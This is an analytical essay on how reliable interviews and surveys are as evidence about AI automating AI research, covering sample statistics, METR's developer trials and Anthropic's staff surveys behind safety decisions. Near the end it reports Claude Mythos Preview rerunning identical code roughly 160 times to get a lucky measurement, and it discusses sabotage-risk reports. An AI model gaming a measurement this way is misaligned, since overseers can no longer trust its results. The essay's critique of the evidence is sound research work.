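The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes 53 interviews that Anthropic conducted with its own employees in August 2025. It also describes a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and data on how they used Anthropic's coding tool.

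Outsiders may come to depend more on interviews, because they can't run benchmarks on models that companies keep to themselves. In Field and colleagues' study, 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only four expected a public release. The main reasons given for withholding them were that a release would help competitors and would use up compute that the company could spend on its own research. Field proposes that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run a standing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies, to learn what they see and expect apart from what their employers say in public. Repeating the same questions in each round could also show changes that a single round can't.

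| Study | Date | Participants | Where the questions start | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 2024 | 8 researchers, one at a time | A typical day, then two specific tests | Tasks rated by ease of automation; estimates of time saved |
| Forethought | March 2024 | 5 company researchers, one at a time | Full automation, applied to a past project and then to the field | Compute as the main limit; progress 2 to 20 times faster |
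| CSET | July 2025 | Researchers, policy experts and forecasters, as a group | How automation might unfold | Four pictures of automation; a list of indicators |
| Anthropic, as described by The AI Report | August 2025 | 53 interviews and a survey of 132 staff | Employees' current use of AI | Reported use and productivity gains |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere, one at a time | How AI will accelerate AI R&D | Three stages; milestones; a split between companies and universities |
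| METR | August–October 2026 | About 15 interviews with Anthropic staff | Whether AI is already accelerating the company's research | Interviews combined with internal data; pace roughly doubled |

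## What can five, eight or twenty-five interviews show?

A single interview can establish that a kind of work exists. P5 told Owen that much of the job was dealing with problems in large compute clusters, so if P5 described it accurately, at least one AI researcher does such work. Eight interviews can't establish how many researchers do it. They are even less able to show that a prediction is correct, because interviewing every AI researcher would still only show what they believed.

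Arguments are like tasks in this respect. P8 argued that researchers need to write their own code to understand it. Few others made this argument, but a forecaster can still judge it on its merits. Small studies are therefore good sources of tasks, reasons and objections, but poor sources of percentages. Owen claims slightly more for the eight interviews, writing that they give a sense of how opinions differ "and even which opinions are more prevalent". But even under ideal conditions, eight people can tell us little about prevalence, as some arithmetic shows.

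### What the counts would mean in a random sample

Suppose Owen had drawn eight names at random from a list of all AI researchers, and all eight had agreed to talk. If a share *p* of the profession holds some view, the chance that exactly *k* of *n* participants hold it is

> C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Six of Owen's eight participants were optimistic about automating AI R&D. If only 35% of the profession were optimistic, the formula gives a 2.2% chance of finding exactly six optimists, 0.3% for seven and 0.02% for eight, or about 2.5% in total. At the other end, if 97% were optimistic, the chance of finding six or fewer would also be about 2.5%. Any share between 35% and 97% is reasonably compatible with the result, and statisticians call this range a *95% confidence interval*. An analyst who calculated such intervals for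 many random samples would capture the true share at least 95% of the time.

| Result | Share of participants | 95% interval for the profession |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 3–65% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 35–97% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 63–100% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 59–93% |

Owen's eight interviews would not even establish that optimists outnumber pessimists. If the profession were evenly split, a random sample of eight would still divide six to two or more unevenly 29% of the time. A unanimous answer from the eight is stronger evidence, but more than a third of the profession could still disagree with it.

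A random sample of 25 people would be enough for some purposes. In Field and colleagues' study, 20 of 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If the profession were evenly split, a random sample of that size would produce 20 or more such answers only about once in 500 tries. Comparisons between groups within the sample are much weaker, because it included only seven current company researchers and nine academics. For example, if six of the company researchers but only three of the academics saw a clear path to automation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

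A small sample can also miss a view entirely. If a share *p* of researchers holds the view, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen participants holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of researchers with the view | Missed by 5 interviews | Missed by 8 | Missed by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 28% |
| 10% | 59% | 43% | 7% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 0.4% |

If there were ten views, each held by 10% of researchers, eight interviews would miss about four of them on average. An interviewer would need 29 participants for a 95% chance of including someone who holds any given one of these views. Interviews also miss views that participants hold but don't mention. If only half of the researchers who hold a 10% view would mention it, eight interviews would miss it about two times in three (the 5% row).

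### Who agrees to talk

None of these studies chose participants at random. Forethought contacted its five participants through the interviewers' professional networks. It calls the sample "small and biased" and thinks it best represents researchers who expect relatively quick progress over the next decade. The estimate that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster may well be higher than the wider field would give.

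Referrals create a similar problem. Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who might disagree, which is a good way to find opponents but leads to people who already have an opinion. The team also contacted authors who had criticized or defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, and recruited from a workshop on self-improving AI models. Both methods have the same effect. One participant, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers think about the subject. If the student is right, the sample differs from the profession in an important way, because it favors people who have already thought about the subject.

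Employees of AI companies usually can't discuss unpublished systems, so the people who know most about the latest automation may decline to be interviewed or answer vaguely. Field and colleagues promised anonymity and let participants review their quotes, which probably helped. But readers can't tell whether two anonymous participants work on the same team.

Colleagues who think alike add less information than strangers do. If participants come in groups of *m* colleagues and the correlation between colleagues' answers is *r*, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is three, so 25 interviews would give about as much information as eight independent ones.

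The refusals are harder to correct for. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 of them did not take part. Of the 25 who did, 20 shared the concern about automated AI research. The share among all 182 could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 shared the concern, to 97%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but we can't narrow the range using the interviews alone.

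Refusals could produce the published result even in a less extreme case. Suppose the 182 people invited were evenly split, with 91 sharing the concern. If 20 of those 91 accepted (22%) and five of the other 91 did (5%), 20 of the 25 participants would share the concern. People tend to be more willing to give an hour to a subject they think is important.

Inviting more people in the same way would not remove this error. With ten times as many invitations and the same acceptance rates, 200 of 250 participants would share the concern. The 95% interval would shrink to roughly 75 to 85%, and a reader would be more confident in a figure that was still 30 points too high. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had about the same response rate, so its 2,778 answers could have the same problem, though they avoid the bias that comes from personal networks.

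Deliberate selection can also be an advantage. A random sample of eight might contain no sceptics, but an interviewer can seek one out. Field and colleagues say they made a point of including contrarian views. This gives a more complete range of opinions but makes the counts harder to interpret, because the number of sceptics depends partly on how many the team recruited.

### When further interviews bring nothing new

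Many qualitative researchers would object to this arithmetic because they use interviews to find the themes that matter, not to estimate shares. They often judge a sample by *thematic saturation*, the point at which further interviews bring up no new themes.

The best-known test of this idea is *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006). The team had asked 60 women at high risk of HIV in Ghana and Nigeria how women talk about sex and how accurately they report it to researchers. They analyzed the transcripts six at a time and counted the new *codes*, or labels for themes, in each batch. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) came from the first six interviews and 100 (92%) from the first twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five. Of the 36 codes that came up most often across all 60 interviews, 34 had appeared in the first six.

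These figures fit the formula for missed views. A theme that 30% of people raise has an 88% chance of appearing in the first six interviews, while one that 10% raise has a 47% chance. Saturation therefore comes much earlier for common themes than for rare ones. Changes to the codes may also have hidden some new ideas. The team revised the basic definitions of ten codes as it went along, and seven of the revisions made the code broader, so some later remarks could fit under an existing code.

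*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed later tests and found that interview studies usually reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. In one study, nine interviews yielded 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand what participants meant by them. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) suggests about nine interviews for themes and 24 for their meaning. By these standards, Forethought's five interviews are too few, Owen's eight are just short of the nine suggested for themes, and Field and colleagues' 25 are enough for both themes and meaning.

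But most of the groups in those tests were more uniform than AI researchers are. Of the 22 sets of interviews and group discussions that Hennink and Kaiser compared, 18 came from fairly uniform groups, such as patients with the same disease. A study of water problems in four countries needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the themes the countries shared. Field and colleagues' participants ranged from company researchers to a PhD student in a neighbouring science, and no single group had more than nine members. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* adds that studies may need more participants if they ask looser questions or develop their codes from the transcripts. Owen's study and Field and colleagues' study did both.

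Owen's results suggest that saturation depends on how specific the themes are. At least two participants raised each of the five main weaknesses of AI, from reliability to novelty, so a ninth participant would probably have repeated some of them. But Owen illustrates each of the eight kinds of task suggested for future tests with one participant's words, and a ninth might well have added another kind.

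Guest and colleagues also defend small samples with *consensus theory*, a mathematical argument from anthropology. It starts from the premise that people who know a subject well agree with one another more than novices do. If they know it very well, as few as four can give extremely accurate answers. The theory assumes that a truth exists and that the participants have experienced it. That is reasonable for questions about how researchers debug a training run, but it does not hold for the date when AI will take over debugging, which nobody has experienced. Researchers disagree widely about such dates, which under consensus theory is a sign that they lack the relevant knowledge.

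Saturation means that another interview this month would add little, but in a field that changes quickly, an interview next year might add a lot. In 2024, Owen's participants could only imagine agents that run experiments from a written description. Researchers who now supervise such agents every day can describe tasks and failures that no one could have described in 2024. A team that can conduct 24 interviews might therefore learn more from three rounds of eight, a year apart, than from all 24 at once.

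In 2016, Malterud and colleagues proposed judging samples by their *information power* instead. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that a study needs fewer participants if it has a narrow aim, participants with specific relevant experience, an established theory and good dialogue, and if it analyzes individual cases in depth instead of comparing many. Forethought's study does well on aim and experience, because it covered one scenario and interviewed five people who had worked at leading companies. Field and colleagues asked about technology, company behaviour, risks and regulation, so their 25 interviews may contain less on any one topic than the number suggests. Information power explains why a few good interviews can be useful, but it doesn't specify how many are needed, and it doesn't make six of eight interviewees a basis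 for estimating a percentage of the profession.

Interviewers could at least test for saturation. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule proposed by Francis and colleagues, in which researchers analyze an initial set of perhaps ten interviews and continue until, say, three in a row produce no new themes. Owen, Forethought, and Field and colleagues do not report such a test. It would take little work, since a team only has to note which interview each theme first came from.

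### Who decides what a participant meant

Every count in these studies also depends on how somebody labelled the answers. With eight participants, moving one person from "somewhat optimistic" to "pessimistic" changes the result by 12.5 percentage points. Researchers usually check their labels by having two people code the same transcripts separately. They often report the agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

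> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each decide that 20 of 25 participants are worried about automation, and they agree on 21 of the 25 people. Their agreement is 84%, but it would be 68% on average if they had assigned their "worried" labels at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Guest and colleagues discussed any code that scored 0.5 or less and recoded transcripts where necessary. Their overall kappa was 0.82.

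Owen reports no second coder. In Field and colleagues' study, the first author alone developed the codes, so the team acknowledges it could not calculate agreement between coders. For the four charts that sort participants by their views, the team had Anthropic's AI model Claude label the anonymized transcripts one at a time. One prompt asked Claude to pull out quotes about whether companies would release models capable of AI research, then choose a code from 0 (no clear position) to 3 (expects public release) and state how explicit the evidence was. Asking for quotes is sensible because a person can check them, but the team does not report comparing Claude's labels with a person's.

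The team also told Claude in the prompt whether the participant worked at a leading company, a university or elsewhere. This is a problem because the charts compare these groups' views. If Claude expected academics to be sceptical, it could have read a professor's ambiguous answer as scepticism and exaggerated the split between companies and universities. There is no evidence that this happened, but the team could have ruled it out by withholding the affiliation.

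The published counts depend heavily on definitions. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced AI systems for internal use. In the chart, only half of the 20 participants with a clear answer expected this, and adding the six with mixed views brings the total to 16. The two questions differ slightly, which may explain the gap, but a reader who saw only one figure would conclude that either half or two thirds expected this.

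Anthropic took more care in an earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude. Its researchers labelled some conversations by hand and revised their definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. This check is useful, but as the example above shows, 80% agreement can be unimpressive if most cases belong to one category. Outsiders can't run a similar check on Field and colleagues' interviews, because the team promised participants it would delete the transcripts after the research was complete.

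### Interviews conducted by AI

These samples are so small partly because interviews take up an interviewer's time. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher et al., 2025) studies whether language models could replace human interviewers and so hold in-depth conversations with as many people as a survey can reach.

Anthropic (2025) tried this on a large scale with its Anthropic Interviewer tool. Claude drafts the questions, and human researchers edit them. The tool then holds a typed conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each participant, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Afterwards, a researcher uses the tool to go through the transcripts, while a separate AI system groups the answers into themes and counts them. In the first test, the tool interviewed 1,250 working people recruited through crowdworking websites: 1,000 from a broad range of occupations, 125 from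 creative professions and 125 scientists. The interviews averaged 12 or 13 minutes and totalled about 260 hours, compared with Owen's eight.

The scientists' answers resembled what Owen had heard. The scientists mostly used AI for reading the literature, coding and writing, and said it could not yet handle core work such as generating hypotheses. Trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of the interviews. A mathematician said checking AI's output took so long that using AI saved no time, a problem four of Owen's participants also described. A microbiologist had worked with a bacterial strain that required certain steps when the cells reached particular colours. People had to see these colours for themselves because hardly anyone wrote them down. These accounts show that some of the obstacles Owen found also exist outside AI research.

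As evidence about AI researchers, though, the sample is hardly larger than Owen's. The 125 scientists came from more than 50 disciplines. Data scientists, the closest group Anthropic lists, made up 6% of them, or seven or eight people. If the scientists had been sampled at random, the 79% would have an interval of about 71 to 86%, but scientists who sign up on crowdworking sites may differ a lot from those who don't.

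Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* shows even more clearly that a large sample doesn't remove bias. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited Claude users to an interview, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude rated 67% of them as positive about AI overall. The margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about a third of a percentage point. But the participants were active users, so people who had tried Claude and given up on it were largely absent. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which Anthropic acknowledges may have made people dwell on the positive.

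Open questions leave gaps in the data from large samples too. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude inferred people's occupations and productivity gains from what they happened to mention. In 42% of the interviews, it could not tell whether AI had made the person more productive. Those people may have seen no gain or talked about something else. Anthropic recommends confirming the results with surveys that ask directly.

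Anthropic's tool spent less time on an entire interview than Owen's plan allows for the two prepared evaluations alone. An AI interview could technically last an hour, but fewer people might finish it. Anthropic's tool also can't hear hesitation or see facial expressions, and participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed their answers. Cotter, De and Kumar make a more fundamental objection in *AI interviewers can't connect with people the way human researchers can*, arguing that AI interviewers can collect data but can't produce meaning. This objection matters less for listing tasks than for judging whether a researcher's confidence is sincere or merely what colleagues expect.

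Researchers might be more open with a machine on some subjects. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites evidence that people answer sensitive questions more candidly through an anonymous digital interface than to a human interviewer. An academic who fears looking like a crackpot might welcome that anonymity. The paper also cites a study of 395 interviews about investing in shares, in which AI-assisted interviews produced deeper analysis than traditional ones. But candour also depends on who will read the transcript. Anthropic says it may share responses from interviews after 23 March 2026 with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the choices participants make during the session. A researcher at a rival company would have good reason not to tell Claude about their employer's unreleased systems.

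Design mistakes also matter more when an AI runs the interviews. A human interviewer who asks a leading question may notice that the interviewee looks puzzled and drop it, whereas one poor instruction to the AI can affect all 1,250 conversations. Anthropic's instructions to the tool included the team's hypotheses about each group, which could have steered the questions towards confirming them.

Large samples make such effects much easier to detect. With 125 participants, a team could give a random half the specific evaluations before the five-year predictions, and a difference of about 18 percentage points between the halves would be hard to attribute to chance. The team could also invite a random sample from a list of conference authors, offer everyone an AI-run interview, and have human interviewers concentrate on persuading a random selection of those who didn't reply to take part. Even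 20 such interviews would begin to show whether people who refuse think differently from those who accept.

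## How reliable are researchers' reports about AI in their own work?

Even a representative sample of researchers could be wrong about how AI affects their work. To say how much faster AI makes them, they have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. METR ran the most direct test of how well people make this estimate.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each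 task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been small, though even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction the developers believed they had seen. METR also offered to pay outside experts for accurate predictions of the result, and they were further off than the developers. The 34 economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

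The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. The measured slowdown also rests on times they logged themselves, one task at a time. They could tell METR which tasks were long and how long they had worked, but not how AI had affected their speed. This suggests that forecasters can trust Owen's participants more on how they spend their week than on how many hours an agent would save them.

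METR's team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. When using AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily lead them to underestimate how long they had worked, though METR found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

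The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the setting. These developers knew their code very well, and their projects averaged more than a million lines and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still help a great deal in small new projects or unfamiliar code. An AI researcher writing a quick prototype is closer to those conditions. The trial also can't show whether people misjudge AI by as much when it does help them.

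### When developers no longer wanted to work without AI

The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the real gain was probably larger than these estimates.

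Some developers refused to join METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

A few missing tasks can greatly change a trial's estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will find no saving.

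The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that they held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that the newer models did.

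Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some had trouble saying how long a task had taken. If a developer starts an agent at ten, reviews a colleague's code until eleven and then spends ten minutes checking the agent's work, the task could count as ten minutes or seventy. Self-reported times, which had made the first trial possible, were therefore less reliable.

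According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models probably speed developers up materially, but this way of measuring the effect no longer works. Forecasters therefore rely more on what people say about AI, and measurements to check those reports against have become harder to obtain.

### Working faster and producing more value

Researchers' reports also depend on what the interviewer asks them to compare. *Speed uplift* is how much faster AI makes someone at their tasks, and *value uplift* is how much more valuable their work becomes in total. The two can differ a lot if AI changes which tasks people choose.

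METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, which go to research, the whole week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website is worth as much as six hours of research, the week's output is worth 42 hours of research instead of 40, a value uplift of 1.05. The speed uplift on the tasks the academic did before AI is 1, because AI didn't help with any of them.

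Large time savings on some tasks can also have a modest effect on total output. In an example from METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), Claude cuts the time for some tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast. Under a standard economic assumption about how tasks combine, total output rises by only about 17% (roughly 0.11 × ln 5, where 0.11 is the weight of those tasks in the total). METR suspects that even this is too high, because people bring Claude the particular tasks it is good at, and the saving may not hold for similar ones.

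For METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), 349 technical workers answered questions about both kinds of uplift between February and April 2026. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people. There were also 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed something. METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and asked about it in three ways:

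- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people just like you who had no AI, how many would it have to hire?
- What fraction of the value could you have delivered without AI? METR designed this question so that the answers would be roughly the reciprocal of those about months, with four months corresponding to one quarter.

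The median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, while the median speed uplift was 3. METR had expected the speed uplift to be higher, because people use AI for quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. It had also expected the number of replacements to exceed the number of months, because two people rarely get twice as much done as one, but the answers didn't clearly show this.

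Individual respondents gave fairly consistent answers, but so did the developers in METR's first trial, who gave nearly the same wrong answer before and after using the tools. On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is close to what the developers in the trial believed at the time, when AI was slowing them down.

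METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth. They may also have adjusted too far, or may do work in which AI helps less.

METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public results, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others gave descriptions of what agents could do that seemed implausible. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased speed or quantity more than value. The remaining two had given too little detail to judge. METR did not check the lowest claims this way, so this can't show whether the answers were too high on average.

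Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those who did may have thought about AI more than others or had unusual views. METR staff and their contacts were far more likely to respond. The survey also asked people how they divide their time, as Owen's interviews did. About two thirds of respondents had at least one anomaly in their answers. The most common was an impossible division of time, such as minimum shares adding up to 150% or more. METR removed only the ten worst cases. Forecasters who base a model on how interviewees divide their week should at least check that the shares can total 100%.

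### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic has asked its own engineers and researchers several times how much AI helps them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of them in August 2025 and interviewed the first 53 who responded to an interview request. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

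They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Together with the 59%, this implies that about 16% of all their work was new. The new work included useful experiments, but also optional dashboards and small repairs that people had been putting off. Such repairs add to the amount of work done, but they don't necessarily make the next model arrive sooner.

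The interviews explained some patterns that the averages didn't show. The answers about time saved fell into two clusters, because some people spent considerably *more* time on the tasks they did with Claude. Some had to debug code they hadn't written, while others tested more thoroughly or persisted with problems they would once have abandoned. More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Most still checked what Claude produced and tended to give it tasks that were easy to verify, unimportant or boring.

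Anthropic could compare the answers with its records. When its engineers adopted the coding tool Claude Code, the number of code changes merged per engineer per day rose by 67%, roughly in line with the 50% that staff reported. But Becker and colleagues warn that people can raise such counts by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 coding sessions and found that Claude's longest series of actions without human input grew from an average of about 10 to 21 between February and August 2025. This supports what staff said about delegating more, but it is weak evidence of how much more valuable their work became.

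The answers were not anonymous, and every respondent worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have inflated the results. It recruited about half of the respondents through posts on internal channels and the rest by messaging 207 people directly, 31% of whom responded. Enthusiasts and people with strong complaints may have been more willing to answer than others.

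### When sixteen answers supported a safety decision

In February 2026, Anthropic used a much smaller staff survey to help decide how to classify a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its safety policy required it to determine whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If so, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them.

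Anthropic had built tests for this purpose, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. In one, the model had to speed up low-level code. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental software around it. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It deliberately included people who were not among Claude's heaviest users, because the heaviest users' work might be unusually easy to automate.

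The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and *scaffolding*, the software that organizes a model's work. Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the five more optimistic respondents had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five, concluded that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher.

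Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it called its case for this more tenuous than for any earlier model and still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

A few weeks later, METR began an outside review of Anthropic's broader claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR treats the survey's small sample as a minor issue and the answer scale as a more serious one. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a million. Sixteen such answers can't show that a risk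 is very low, and neither could a much larger number of them.

METR also doubted that staff could judge this question well, partly because of its own trial, in which developers got an easier question wrong. The staff had to estimate what a model they might hardly have used could do after three months of improvements to its tools.

The survey's wording may have pushed the answers downwards. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", the stricter set of safeguards at stake, and staff read at the start that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level "out or in". The key question appeared in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers these issues minor too, but they all favour a lower answer.

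The follow-up had a similar imbalance, because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied greater risk. If any of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only make the model look weaker. Discussing people's answers with them may also put more pressure on them than a form does, though METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

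The conversations did not quite produce the unanimous result that Anthropic reported either. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, but was "clearly answering something different". METR objected that in fact fifteen people had given answers below 50% and one hadn't answered. It dropped the objection from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements, while the risk report left out that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger.

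Two more of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator of whether AI could automate dangerous research in other fields. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. AI researchers can't provide much of that evidence, since they know little about automating work in a biology laboratory. The second objection is that the question about replacement covers only complete automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

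Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

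### What "four times as productive" could mean

Anthropic surveyed staff again about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6. One of 18 respondents thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had before, but it didn't do so this time. The share who saw a replacement as likely or already possible was no higher than the five in 16 who had initially said so about Opus 4.6. With so few respondents this may be chance, but it suggests that the question was too coarse to detect the improvement.

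Anthropic gave more weight to staff's daily experience, and it published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments at the end of an optimization task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. Outsiders can judge such an incident for themselves, but they can't judge a vote given without details. However, Anthropic chose the examples to show the model's limits. It also investigated several early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. Anthropic notes that it checked only claims that favoured the model.

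A separate poll asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. On average, they said they were about four times as productive. METR describes it as a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack.

| Who answered | About when | Gain they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers in METR's first trial | Early 2025 | 20% less time per task (in fact, 19% more) |
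| 132 Anthropic staff | August 2025 | 50% more productive (mean) |
| 16 Anthropic staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% more productive (median); 152% (mean) |
| About 130 Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times as productive (geometric mean) |
| 349 technical workers surveyed by METR | February–April 2026 | 1.4–2 times the value; 3 times the speed (medians) |

Anthropic's three figures rise steeply, from 1.5 to about 2.5 to 4, but they aren't directly comparable because they come from different people and use different kinds of average. Opus 4.6 doubled productivity according to the median answer but multiplied it by 2.5 according to the mean, because individual answers ranged from 30% to 700%.

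Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, objected that Anthropic had not published the question or explained how seriously it took the result. If staff meant that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, much of that work could be things nobody would have done by hand, like the academic's website. Greenblatt contrasts this with *serial labour acceleration*, in which AI is as useful as letting everyone do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. AI could also be as useful to a company as having four times as many employees, which would help less because extra people have to coordinate and can't always work in parallel. METR's question about months resembles the serial version, and its question about replacements resembles the one with more employees.

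Greenblatt's own rough guess for serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55. Had the figure really been four, Greenblatt would have expected AI to be able to automate coding in 1.3 years rather than about four. Anthropic thought that productivity would have to rise by roughly another factor of ten, to about 40, before the pace of AI progress doubled, whereas Greenblatt thought that a serial acceleration of about five would be enough. The published evidence doesn't settle whether they disagree about how progress works or Anthropic simply didn't understand its poll as measuring what Greenblatt had in mind.

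Interviews also helped Anthropic explain why its models had begun to improve faster before Mythos Preview. The company asked the people behind the main advances whether AI had contributed much, and they said it had not. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public. Developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so that result gives no reason to think Anthropic's researchers underestimated it. But the researchers might still have understated AI's role because they wanted credit for their own ideas, and only Anthropic and a few outside reviewers know the details.

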